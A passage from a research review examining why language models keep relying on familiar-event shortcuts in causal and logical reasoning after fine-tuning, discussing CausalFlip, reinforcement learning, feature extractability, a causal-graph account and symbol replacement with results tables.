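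A model can score well on most tests by repeating what it learned in training, but *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) is designed so that doing this lowers its score. In the paper's example, a model might learn from its training questions that a fire alarm causes people to evacuate, firefighters to arrive and sprinklers to start. If the answer to "Does a fire alarm going off cause...?" was always yes in training, the model may also say that the alarm causes a fire.

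CausalFlip therefore pairs questions that involve the same three events but have opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no. The second is whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams, and the answer is yes. One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A model that simply remembered the answer "no" for these three events would get the other question wrong.

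If all the pairs were like this, a model could succeed by learning to answer no to every question of the first form. Wang and colleagues prevented this by including an equal number of pairs with the answers reversed. One of these pairs is about typing practice, typing speed and city budget week. The answer to the first question is yes, because practice increases speed during budget week, and the answer to the second is no, because budget week causes neither. The researchers also used two styles of wording equally often and replaced events that appeared too often in one category.

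The umbrella pair belongs to the confounder set, in which one event causes two others. In the chain set, one event causes a second, which causes a third. In the collider set, two events each cause a third. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately by three methods:

- Answer-only training, in which the model learns to say yes or no
- Explicit reasoning, in which it first learns to write a causal justification, for example that there is no causal path from X to Y
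- Implicit reasoning, in which the training program gradually stops penalising mistakes in that justification, starting from its first words

The third method minimises

L(t) = −Σₖ mₖ(t) × log P(sₖ | question, earlier tokens) − log P(answer | question, justification)

where sₖ is the k-th token of the justification. At training step t, mₖ(t) is 0 for the first r(t) tokens and 1 for the rest, and r(t) grows as training continues. The penalty for a wrong final answer always remains. Wang and colleagues hope that the model will come to carry out the reasoning internally. But the formula leaves the justification in the training text, and their description of the test has these models writing reasoning steps before the answer too, so "implicit" may be too strong a word.

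Each test set had 1,000 questions. The accuracy figures are percentages, and the rows marked "with prefix" belong to a further experiment described below.

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answer only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Explicit reasoning | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Implicit reasoning | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |
| Explicit reasoning, with prefix | 69.9 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
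| Implicit reasoning, with prefix | 76.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 |

Answer-only training was practically useless: the model scored 52.9% before training and 52.4% after. Wang and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model rely on semantic correlations, meaning links between the wording of a question and its answer. But a model that always repeated the answer to the training partner would score 0%, and one that guessed would score 50%, so 52.4% looks more like guessing. A mixture of correct reasoning and misleading memories could produce the same average, so it would help to know how often the trained and untrained models each repeated the partner's answer.

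Training on justifications helped a great deal, but it also gave the model more information. Each justification describes how three events are related, and the test questions are about the same three events. If the model learns that umbrella sales do not lead to traffic jams but share a cause with them, it can answer the partner question from memory. Remembering this relationship is more useful than remembering a yes or no, but it doesn't show that the model could judge three events it had never seen in training.

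The design may also let models use topic as a shortcut. Umbrellas, traffic jams and monsoons are related topics, but city budget week has nothing to do with typing. By the researchers' definitions, the reversed pairs in all three sets contain one event that is causally unrelated to the other two. If that event is usually off topic as well, a model could answer both forms of question by checking whether all three events share a topic. This shortcut resembles the reliance on similarity that Han and Wang found in models fine-tuned on COPA.

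CausalFlip also differs from Gui and Ji's tests in that its correct answers agree with common knowledge, such as the fact that monsoons increase umbrella sales. The misleading link comes from the fine-tuning data, and knowledge from pre-training should help the model avoid relying on it. The benchmark therefore does not show whether training on justifications would help when the premises contradict what the model already knows.

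### Semantic bias or distraction

Wang and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reasoning further by adding irrelevant text before each justification in the training data. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points with explicit reasoning and 9.2 points with implicit reasoning. They took the larger drop as a sign that explicit reasoning depends more on semantics and less on causal structure.

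A simpler explanation is that the prefix distracted the model. The prefix was the same for every question, so it could not suggest yes for some events and no for others, as the kind of semantic bias that CausalFlip was built to detect would require. But it could make the model worse at its task in general, for instance by making it learn and write more text before reaching the useful part.

The comparison also favours implicit reasoning, because that method stops penalising errors on the earliest tokens first, and here those tokens are the prefix. The explicit version has to keep learning to reproduce the prefix throughout training. The result shows that implicit reasoning handles useless text at the start of a justification better, but this does not make it less biased.

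A better test would compare two prefixes of equal length, one neutral and one that suggests the wrong answer, for example by remarking that people with umbrellas hold up traffic. If the second lowered accuracy much more, the difference would measure semantic bias.

Without the prefix, implicit reasoning was 6.7 points more accurate on the chain set, and the two methods differed by less than one point on the other sets. All versions used one fixed random seed, so the variation in scores between training runs is unknown.

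### Training against plausibility

Several entries in the 2026 competition on syllogisms changed the training data or the training penalty to discourage models from judging by plausibility. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system based on mDeBERTa-v3, a multilingual relative of BERT. A rule-based program generated its training syllogisms. The penalty gave extra weight to the groups of examples on which the model did worst, included a term for bias that changed during training, and encouraged the model to judge the same logical structure consistently across different wordings.

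This approach resembles Han and Wang's added penalty for COPA because it discourages the shortcut even when the shortcut would usually be right. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that small models reached up to 90% accuracy when given the syllogisms in both logical notation and ordinary language, and that formal notation can reduce content bias. Fine-tuning evidently does not have to preserve the bias, and its effect depends on whether the training examples and the penalty distinguish logic from plausibility.

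### Reinforcement learning

All the fine-tuning described so far is supervised, meaning that the model learns to reproduce given answers or reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on this method, so it matters whether it teaches models something different from supervised fine-tuning.

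*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on causal calculations. ("RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answers.) Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables, v0 to v9, with all their causal links and probabilities. The model must then calculate the probability of each value of one variable after an observation, after an intervention, or in a counterfactual case.

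In one problem, v1 depends on v2 and v5, and someone sets v2 to 0. Then v1 has an 83% chance of being 0 if v5 is 0, and a 22% chance if v5 is 1. There is a 49% chance that v5 is 0 and a 51% chance that it is 1, so the overall chance that v1 is 0 is 0.83 × 0.49 + 0.22 × 0.51, or about 0.52. Harder problems require this kind of sum over several variables in a row.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 8,000 problems of each type. Under reinforcement learning, the reward was

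reward = 0.8 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (score for format)

where "correct" meant within about 0.01 of the true probabilities. Under supervised training, the models learned to give the answer directly. The table shows accuracy in percent on the type of problem used in training, leaving out problems where the observation or intervention made no measurable difference. The untrained models wrote out their reasoning.

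| Problem type and model size | Untrained, with reasoning | Supervised, answer only | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention, 3B | 16.5 | 56.4 | 50.0 |
| Intervention, 7B | 51.0 | 58.2 | 90.4 |
| Intervention, 32B | 89.4 | 69.8 | 97.4 |
| Observation, 3B | 7.2 | 36.0 | 26.3 |
| Observation, 7B | 18.6 | 40.4 | 57.4 |
| Observation, 32B | 58.7 | 48.0 | 78.0 |

Reinforcement learning did much better for the two larger models and worse for the smallest. On counterfactual problems, neither method brought any model above 19%. Where reinforcement learning worked, its advantage was greatest on problems with many relevant variables. Both versions of the 32B model were almost perfect on the simplest intervention problems. On the most complex ones, the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 85.6%, compared with 22.1% for the other.

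Reinforcement learning also carried over better to other types of problem. A 32B model trained only on observation problems got 97.5% of the intervention problems right after reinforcement learning and 68.4% after supervised training. Lu and colleagues cite several earlier studies that also found better generalisation from reinforcement learning.

However, the main comparison changes both the training method and the form of the answer, because only the models trained by reinforcement learning wrote out their reasoning. With written reasoning and no fine-tuning, the 32B model beat its supervised version by about 20 points on interventions and 11 on observations. Reinforcement learning added another 8 and 19 points, respectively. Gui and Ji also found large gains from supervised training on reasoning instead of answers alone, as did Wang and colleagues. Part of the apparent advantage of reinforcement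 learning may therefore come from the written steps.

Before training, the smallest model tried to do the calculations but usually got them wrong. Afterwards, it largely stopped calculating and often answered immediately. Lu and colleagues suggest that it stopped because calculating so rarely earned a reward. The larger models, which succeeded more often from the start, learned to calculate in smaller steps and made fewer errors in probability.

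Variables called v0 to v9 have no familiar causes or effects, so the study does not test whether reinforcement learning reduces the influence of event knowledge. There is reason to doubt that training on familiar examples alone would reduce it. The reward depends on the final answer and its format, and common knowledge always gives the correct answer to the familiar PrOntoQA questions. A model that wrote a few plausible steps and then answered from memory would earn the full reward. A direct test would train the same model by each method on the same familiar questions, with written reasoning both times, and compare its accuracy on familiar, meaningless and contradictory content.

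## Explanations of why the shortcut survives fine-tuning

After fine-tuning on thousands of familiar PrOntoQA questions, Qwen2.5-3B answered every familiar test question correctly but still did far worse on contradictory ones. One possible reason is that training on familiar examples never penalises the shortcut. Gui and Ji instead point to a hidden influence from pre-training that links the events in a question to the answer. A broader explanation is that fine-tuning mostly brings out tendencies a model already has. All three could be partly right, but they imply different ways to remove the shortcut.

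### Examples that never penalise the shortcut

A hypothetical classifier with only two weights shows how training on familiar examples can go wrong. It judges whether a conclusion follows, and the correct label is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Its inputs are 2c and s. Structure, s, is +1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one, so it always equals the label. Content, c, is +1 if the conclusion is plausible, −1 if it is implausible and 0 if the words are meaningless. The factor of 2 makes content the stronger signal. The classifier computes

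score = w₁ × 2c + w₂ × s

and answers yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative.

In training, content also equals the label, so the inputs are (2, 1) when the answer is yes and (−2, −1) when it is no. The training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here, that direction is the inputs multiplied by the label, which gives (2, 1) for both kinds of example. If both weights start at zero, w₁ therefore always stays twice as large as w₂. With weights of 2 and 1, the scores in favour of the correct label are:

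| Content | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 | 5 |
| Meaningless | 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Contradictory | 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 | −3 |

The classifier gets familiar items right by a wide margin, meaningless ones right by a narrow margin, and contradictory ones wrong. Weights of 0 and 5 would give the same score of 5 on every training example and would also classify everything else correctly, but nothing in the training data favours them. Adding more familiar examples would only push the weights further in the same direction. This fits the finding that thousands of extra PrOntoQA questions did little to improve performance on contradictory content.

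Qwen2.5-3B's scores were in the same order as the classifier's, but Qwen still got most contradictory questions right, while the classifier would get none right. Qwen must therefore have made some use of the stated rules.

Contradictory training examples would push the classifier to change, but it might change slowly. Suppose 5% of the examples are contradictory and training minimises the squared error. The weights eventually reach 0 and 1, which is the correct solution. During training, the error in each of two directions shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the data push in that direction. λ is about 4.84 for the direction that familiar examples mainly train and about 0.16 for the direction at right angles to it, so learning in the second direction takes about 31 times as long.

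Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, prove a similar result for linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters. The networks learn the features of large clusters faster, and those features can also keep more influence at the end of training. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles, the final weight of a cluster's feature has the size

πm / (v + πm²)

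where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and v is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. With no variance, both get a weight of 1. A few counterexamples may therefore fail to remove a shortcut even after long training, if the examples vary a lot in other ways.

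Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that non-linear networks, which include language models, rely on shortcuts more than linear ones do. They generated data with two features, one less reliable but easier to pick up. In some tests, the easy feature indicated the right label 85% of the time and the other 90%, but the easy one was 64 times as strong in the input. Linear networks relied on the easy feature little more than a statistically optimal classifier would. A single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to create a bias toward it, and deeper networks were more biased.

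The two-weight classifier is linear and still relies more on content, because content and structure never conflict in its training data. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the features sometimes conflicted, so a linear network could learn how much weight to give each one. Their result suggests that a language model could keep a shortcut even when some training examples contradict it.

### Features that are easy to extract

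Researchers can measure how easily a feature can be read from a language model's activations, though no single number in the model corresponds to the factor of 2. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this measurement predicts which features a model uses after fine-tuning.

They started from a puzzle about BERT. After fine-tuning on inference examples, BERT tended to accept that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. This shortcut gave the right answer on 90% of the training examples with this kind of overlap. Yet other researchers had read who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so the model had the information it needed but was not using it.

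Lovering and colleagues measured how hard a feature is to extract by its minimum description length (MDL). This is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the model's activations. If a classifier quickly learns to detect the feature, the labels take few bits. They then compared the shortcut with the feature that really determines the answer:

relative extractability = MDL(shortcut) / MDL(real feature)

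A high value means that the real feature is comparatively easy to extract.

The first experiment used a small network without pre-training and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the number 2 appeared. When the real rule was whether the number 1 appeared, which is about as easy to detect, the network learned it even though only 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples, sequences in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. When the real rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, its relative extractability (how easy it is to detect compared with the shortcut) was about 0.001, and the network failed to learn it even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

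Next, they fine-tuned pre-trained models to recognise grammatical sentences. In one of the 20 training sets, "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" was correct and the same sentence with "wounds" was not. The real feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each set, they found the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed to become almost perfect at the task. The easier the real feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the real feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 learned the right rule without any counterexamples.

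The two-weight classifier behaves the same way. If the factor of 2 becomes 0.5, gradient descent gives weights proportional to 0.5 and 1, and the scores are 1.25, 1 and 0.75. The classifier is then correct on all three kinds of content, even though every training example is still familiar.

Shortcuts also seem to survive reinforcement learning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when a prompt had a certain feature and negative text when it did not. In one task, the feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review". GPT-2 needed 5% counterexamples in its training data to stop relying on the shortcut in that task, compared with 1% in a task with an easier feature and 50% in a task that involved counting spaces. The researchers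 left out training runs that failed to produce a good policy and tested only one shortcut at a time.

More pre-training can make the right feature easier to learn. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports 3,471 fine-tuning runs on examples that fitted both a surface rule and a grammatical one, using versions of the model RoBERTa pre-trained on different amounts of text. It concludes that RoBERTa comes to prefer grammatical rules, but only after enough pre-training.

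Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They also studied grammar, so applying their result to events is a further step. Lepori and colleagues found that pre-training makes plausibility easy to read from a model's activations. To complete the argument, someone would have to measure the MDL of plausibility and validity in the same model, then check whether the ratio of the two predicts how many contradictory examples the model needs to stop relying on plausibility.

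### Gui and Ji's causal graph

Gui and Ji describe the problem with a causal graph of how a question and its answer come about:

E → X ← S → Y

E stands for the events, S for the logical structure, X for the prompt and Y for the reasoning and answer. In the fire-alarm example, E is the alarm and the evacuation, and S is the form "if P then Q, and P, so Q". The events and the structure together determine the prompt's wording, but only the structure determines the answer.

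Events and structure are unrelated at first, but a known prompt links them, just as a ringing alarm links smoke and a test. Gui and Ji argue that E and S become linked in this way in the pre-training data, and that a model therefore learns to connect events with answers. They start by summing over every possible combination of events e and structure s:

(1) P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s, e, X) × P(e, s | X)

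According to the graph, the prompt and the events say nothing more about the answer once the structure is known. The first factor therefore simplifies to P(Y | s), and the second splits in two:

(2) P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s) × P(s | X) × P(e | X, s)

Gui and Ji locate the bias in the last factor of equation 2, P(e | X, s). The link between events and structure is real, but it has no effect on the answer in that equation, because the probabilities of all possible events add up to 1 for any given structure. For example, if there are two possible events with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their terms add up to P(Y | s) × P(s | X) × (0.8 + 0.2), or just P(Y | s) × P(s | X). Summing over structures then gives Σ P(Y | s) × P(s | X), which is the same unbiased prediction that Gui and Ji reach in equation 5.

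The argument may still hold for a model that identifies the structure imperfectly. Such a model might use the events to guess the structure, which would distort its estimate of P(s | X). But this distortion would come from the model's limitations and does not follow from the equation.

The bias does appear in equation 3. Gui and Ji represent what the model absorbed in pre-training as a hidden confounder, U, which influences both the events and the answer:

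(3) P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | s, u) × P(u) × P(e | u) × P(s) × P(X | s, e) / P(X)

The sum now also covers the possible values u of the confounder. The answer depends on u as well as on structure, and the events carry information about u. In one passage of the paper, U affects the answer through S, but in the equation it affects the answer directly. The equation better fits the paper's explanation that U connects events and answers, which are both made of tokens.

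Suppose the correct answer to a question is "no" and U has two values. If U = 1, the model says yes with a probability of 0.6, and if U = 0, with a probability of 0.1. Both values are equally likely overall, but familiar events are nine times as common with U = 1 as with U = 0. Seeing such events makes U = 1 90% likely, so

P(yes) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

and the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If the events no longer carry any information about U, its two values are equally likely again:

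P(yes) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

The correct answer is now the more likely one. Gui and Ji cut the link by replacing the events with symbols, which turns P(e | u) into P(e):

(4) P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y, u | s) × P(e) × P(s) × P(X | s, e) / P(X) = Σ P(Y | s) × P(s | X) × P(e | X, s)

U still influences the model, which is why P(yes) is 0.35 and not 0.1, but the model's leaning no longer depends on which events the question mentions. Cutting the link can also lower accuracy. If the correct answer were "yes", and the model gave it with probability 0.9 when U = 1 and 0.4 when U = 0, the chance of a correct answer would fall from 0.85 to 0.65. The graph therefore accounts for lower scores on meaningless content than on familiar content, and for even lower scores on contradictory content.

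Finally, Gui and Ji assign the symbols at random, so that events and structure are independent given the prompt:

(5) P(Y | X) = Σ P(e | X) × Σ P(Y | s) × P(s | X) = Σ P(Y | s) × P(s | X)

The algebra does not require this step, because the event term in equation 4 already adds up to 1, but there is a sound practical reason for it. If the letter A always stood for the first cause, a model could learn a new shortcut from the letters. Alphabetical order may have helped the models that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned in a similar way.

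The graph describes how familiar events can affect an answer, but it does not include fine-tuning, so it cannot explain on its own why the link through U survives. One possible reason is that fine-tuning does not penalize the link, because the answer U suggests is usually correct in familiar training questions.

*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that reducing syllogisms to their structure substantially lowers the content effect without heavy fine-tuning. We would expect the same from the two-weight classifier, because its score rises from −3 to 1 when contradictory content becomes meaningless. The reported reduction is therefore not specific evidence for a hidden confounder.

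### Swapping the fine-tuning data

The classifier also shows why a model's starting point can affect the result of fine-tuning. Familiar examples can only add multiples of (2, 1) to its weights. If pre-training left the weights at (4, 0), adding (2, 1) gives (6, 1), and the classifier scores −11 on contradictory items, so it gets them wrong. If pre-training left the weights at (0, 4), the same addition gives (2, 5), and the classifier scores 1, so it gets those items right.

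Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for such an effect in real models. They studied instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many kinds of requests with suitable responses. Their method, cross-tuning, swaps the instruction data between two pre-trained models. If the instruction data determine a model's biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases, but if pre-training determines them, the similarity should be between models with the same pre-trained base.

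Itzhak and colleagues tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds, which made 12 models. Earlier developers had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. On a test of exam questions, the models tuned on their original data still made at least 85% of the gain that full fine-tuning had produced.

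The researchers measured 32 biases, including belief bias in logical arguments. Most of the 32 were biases in management decisions. For example, the researchers asked what share of resources to allocate, with or without first mentioning an irrelevant figure of 74%. Each bias score runs from −1 to 1 and compares answers with and without the element meant to trigger the bias.

The random seed made some difference. When OLMo was fine-tuned on Tulu-2, its status quo bias scores in the three runs were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Averages over three runs were steadier, and their correlation with the scores of the original tuned models was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

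The researchers then treated each model's scores as a list of coordinates and asked which grouping put similar models together. They used several measures, including the silhouette score, which for each model is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to models in its own group and b is its average distance to models in the other group. The result is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. The last column covers six models based on Llama 2 or Mistral, which other developers had tuned on Tulu-2 or a different set of conversations.

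| Grouping | One score per bias | 200 scores per bias | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By a clustering program | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping by base model worked better than grouping by instruction data in every case. The clustering program had no information about how the models had been trained, yet it almost reproduced the division by base model. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training is the main source of the biases and that instruction tuning only modifies them.

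All the silhouette scores are low, though. With one score per bias, models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, and models with the same instruction data were only about 4% closer. The Llama 2 and Mistral results support the same conclusion but are weak evidence on their own. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect division would occur by chance one time in ten.

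OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the base model's influence does not come only from its training text. LoRA may also preserve more of a model's earlier tendencies than full fine-tuning would. The Llama 2 and Mistral results weaken that objection somewhat, because the developers of those models had tuned all the parameters.

The results for belief bias were clearer than the overall ones. The score here is the share of valid arguments that a model accepts when the conclusion is believable, minus the share it accepts when the words are invented. These are averages over the three runs:

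| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the base model shifted the score by about 0.3, while changing the data shifted it by no more than 0.03. But the OLMo models shared the opposite of the usual belief bias. Their negative scores mean that they accepted valid arguments less often when the conclusions were believable.

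### Belief bias before and after instruction tuning

The bias hardly showed in the base model, though it might be expected to if instruction tuning only brings out an existing bias. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had already compared several models before and after tuning. In the table, the OLMo scores come from the cross-tuning study and the others from the 2023 one. For invalid arguments, the score is the share that a model correctly rejects when the conclusion is unbelievable, minus the share it rejects when the words are invented.

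| Model | Valid, before | Valid, after | Invalid, before | Invalid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Every base model had a bias score close to zero, while nearly all the tuned ones were substantially biased. A later version of GPT-3, which was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored 0.21 on valid arguments and 0.65 on invalid ones. The 2023 study concludes that these kinds of training introduce biases or amplify existing ones.

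But a score of zero does not prove that a base model has no bias. A model that guesses or calls every argument valid also scores zero on both measures. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy and bias rose together, which suggests that the earliest version was too poor at the task for content to make a difference. The researchers also used different methods for the two groups, reading the tuned models' answers from the text they wrote but comparing the probabilities of possible answers for the base models. Adding examples of the answer format to the prompt left the base models' belief-bias scores low, so confusion about the format is probably not the whole explanation.

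The measure can also mislead in the other direction. The larger of two Flan-T5 models had a lower bias score on invalid arguments than the smaller one, probably because it wrongly accepted more of the arguments with invented words, which narrowed the gap. Both scores compare familiar content with meaningless content, so neither measures how a model handles a conflict between belief and logic.

McKenna and colleagues found a preference for familiar conclusions in LLaMA and PaLM, neither of which had been fine-tuned. Pre-training can therefore be enough to produce this preference, at least in tasks the base model can do.

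The amount and method of fine-tuning still matter. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.50 on valid arguments, but the versions of T5 that Itzhak and colleagues tuned on a fraction of the same data averaged 0.10. That 0.40 difference is larger than the one between T5 and OLMo in the cross-tuning experiment. Pre-training may determine the direction of a bias while later training has a large effect on its strength.

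Belief bias may rise and then fall as models get better at logic. Among the 14 models in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, more accurate models tended to have smaller belief effects, with a correlation of −0.565. However, a tendency to reject arguments inflates some of the measured effects.

### Predictions that differ

If the shortcut survives because familiar examples never penalise it, adding more of them to the training data should not help, but adding examples that require the logical structure should. Gui and Ji's results on two benchmarks fit this explanation, since the gap nearly closed only on CLadder, where a model cannot answer the training questions from memory alone.

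A strong version of the confounder explanation fits the CLadder results less well. If familiar events keep influencing the answer until someone hides them, ordinary fine-tuning should not have nearly closed the gap on CLadder. Gui and Ji may be right to suggest that PrOntoQA carries stronger biases from pre-training, but the untuned models scored too close to chance on CLadder to confirm it.

Models can also learn shortcuts that do not involve familiar events. For example, BERT learned to use the number of rules in Zhang and colleagues' problems about Alice. A shortcut can therefore form during fine-tuning without a confounder from pre-training, though such a confounder may explain why models so often learn to rely on familiar events.

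Bertolazzi and Gatt (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, found that supervised fine-tuning on syllogisms reduced most of the reasoning biases they studied without making the models less consistent. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning can only bring out what pre-training left, because then it should not be able to remove the bias. Putting examples in the prompt improved performance on valid inferences but did not have the same effect on the biases. In *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, training partly on logical notation reduced the bias but did not remove it. The best model's combined score was 27.8. If its accuracy was 90%, the competition's formula would give a content effect of about 8 points.

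Instruction tuning can also change which features a model relies on. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) describes a test in which the examples in a prompt fitted two different rules. On two tasks with pairs of texts, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while an instruction-tuned version tended to use meaning. The tuned model may have been trained on similar tasks, which could have reduced its reliance on shared words.

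These findings are consistent with the cross-tuning results. Tulu-2 and Flan are general collections that were not designed to penalise belief bias, so swapping one for the other could not test the effect of targeted training. In Lovering and colleagues' account, both pre-training and fine-tuning matter, because pre-training determines how easy each feature is to extract, and this determines how many counterexamples fine-tuning needs.

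Researchers could test these explanations directly by combining the two designs. They could measure how easily plausibility and validity can be extracted from several base models, then fine-tune all of them on logic problems with 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% contradictory content. If only the fine-tuning examples matter, all the models should lose the shortcut at about the same percentage. If pre-training determines the bias, the percentage should make little difference. If extractability determines whether the shortcut survives, each model should need a different percentage of contradictory examples, and the measurements taken before fine-tuning should predict that percentage.

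## Replacing events with symbols and using logic solvers

Developers can hide familiar events from a model instead of training it to ignore them. Symbol replacement substitutes letters for the events in a problem and keeps its logical structure the same. "If the fire alarm rings, people evacuate" might become "if K, then D", and the model has learned nothing in pre-training about what usually follows K. The model can then reason about the letters itself, or developers can use a logic solver, a program that checks by fixed rules whether a conclusion follows.

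### From an alarm clock to letters

Gui and Ji call their version of symbol replacement causality-aware post-training. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads a training question with its answer and identifies the events. Two or three examples, which a language model drafted and people corrected, show it what counts as an event.
2. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the text with a numbered placeholder for each event. An automatic check repeats this step until the placeholders are consistent.
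3. Capital letters, drawn at random for each question, take the place of the placeholders.
4. The researchers fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B on the lettered questions, with answers only or with written reasoning.

A new question goes through the same replacement before the fine-tuned model answers it. In PrOntoQA, the letters replace individuals, categories and adjectives, but words such as "every", "is" and "not" stay because they carry the logical structure. In CLadder, each letter stands for an event that either happens (1) or does not (0). The CLadder question about a husband and an alarm clock changes as follows, if the random letters are K, D and T:

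| Part | Original | With letters |
|---|---|---|
| Causal links | The husband affects his wife and the alarm clock. The wife affects the clock. | K affects D and T. D affects T. |
| Probabilities | The alarm rings with a probability of 42% if the husband does not set it and 51% if he does. | T = 1 has a probability of 42% if K = 0 and 51% if K = 1. |
| Question | Does setting the alarm make it more likely to ring? | Does K = 1 make T = 1 more likely? |

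The calculation is the same in both versions. With "do" marking an intervention, the effect of K on T is

P(T = 1 | do(K = 1)) − P(T = 1 | do(K = 0)) = P(T = 1 | K = 1) − P(T = 1 | K = 0) = 0.51 − 0.42 = 0.09

The observed probabilities can replace the interventional ones because nothing in this small world affects K, which rules out a common cause that could distort the comparison. If the two percentages were swapped, the effect would be −0.09 and the answer would change from yes to no, even though people expect setting an alarm to make it ring. If a model is given only K and T, that expectation can't bias its answer.

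The letters have to be random. When Gui and Ji assigned them in alphabetical order, accuracy rose quickly early in training but ended up significantly lower. They attribute this to new biases that the model learned from the order.

### Gains on unfamiliar content

The table gives accuracy in percent after symbol replacement. The number in brackets is the change from ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data.

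| Benchmark and training text | Training questions | Familiar | Meaningless | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, answers only | 100 | 89.00 (−10.75) | 88.75 (+17.50) | 83.75 (+22.25) |
| PrOntoQA, answers only | 200 | 92.75 (−7.25) | 90.50 (+20.00) | 86.75 (+24.25) |
| PrOntoQA, answers only | 90% of data | 99.25 (−0.75) | 95.50 (+18.25) | 91.50 (+33.50) |
| PrOntoQA, written reasoning | 100 | 87.50 (−12.00) | 81.00 (+2.00) | 82.50 (+11.75) |
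| PrOntoQA, written reasoning | 200 | 95.00 (−5.00) | 92.00 (+11.75) | 88.50 (+13.50) |
| PrOntoQA, written reasoning | 90% of data | 99.50 (−0.50) | 96.75 (+13.00) | 93.00 (+19.00) |
| CLadder, answers only | 100 | 67.21 (−0.39) | 63.57 (+8.00) | 64.42 (+4.32) |
| CLadder, answers only | 200 | 71.35 (+0.87) | 62.50 (−3.61) | 63.75 (−5.10) |
| CLadder, answers only | 90% of data | 87.60 (−2.69) | 80.76 (+0.68) | 89.42 (+2.88) |
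| CLadder, written reasoning | 100 | 75.96 (+7.98) | 69.43 (+6.73) | 77.98 (+9.13) |
| CLadder, written reasoning | 200 | 79.04 (+10.39) | 73.73 (+7.62) | 79.90 (+11.05) |
| CLadder, written reasoning | 90% of data | 93.08 (−2.30) | 88.57 (+0.48) | 94.62 (−1.05) |

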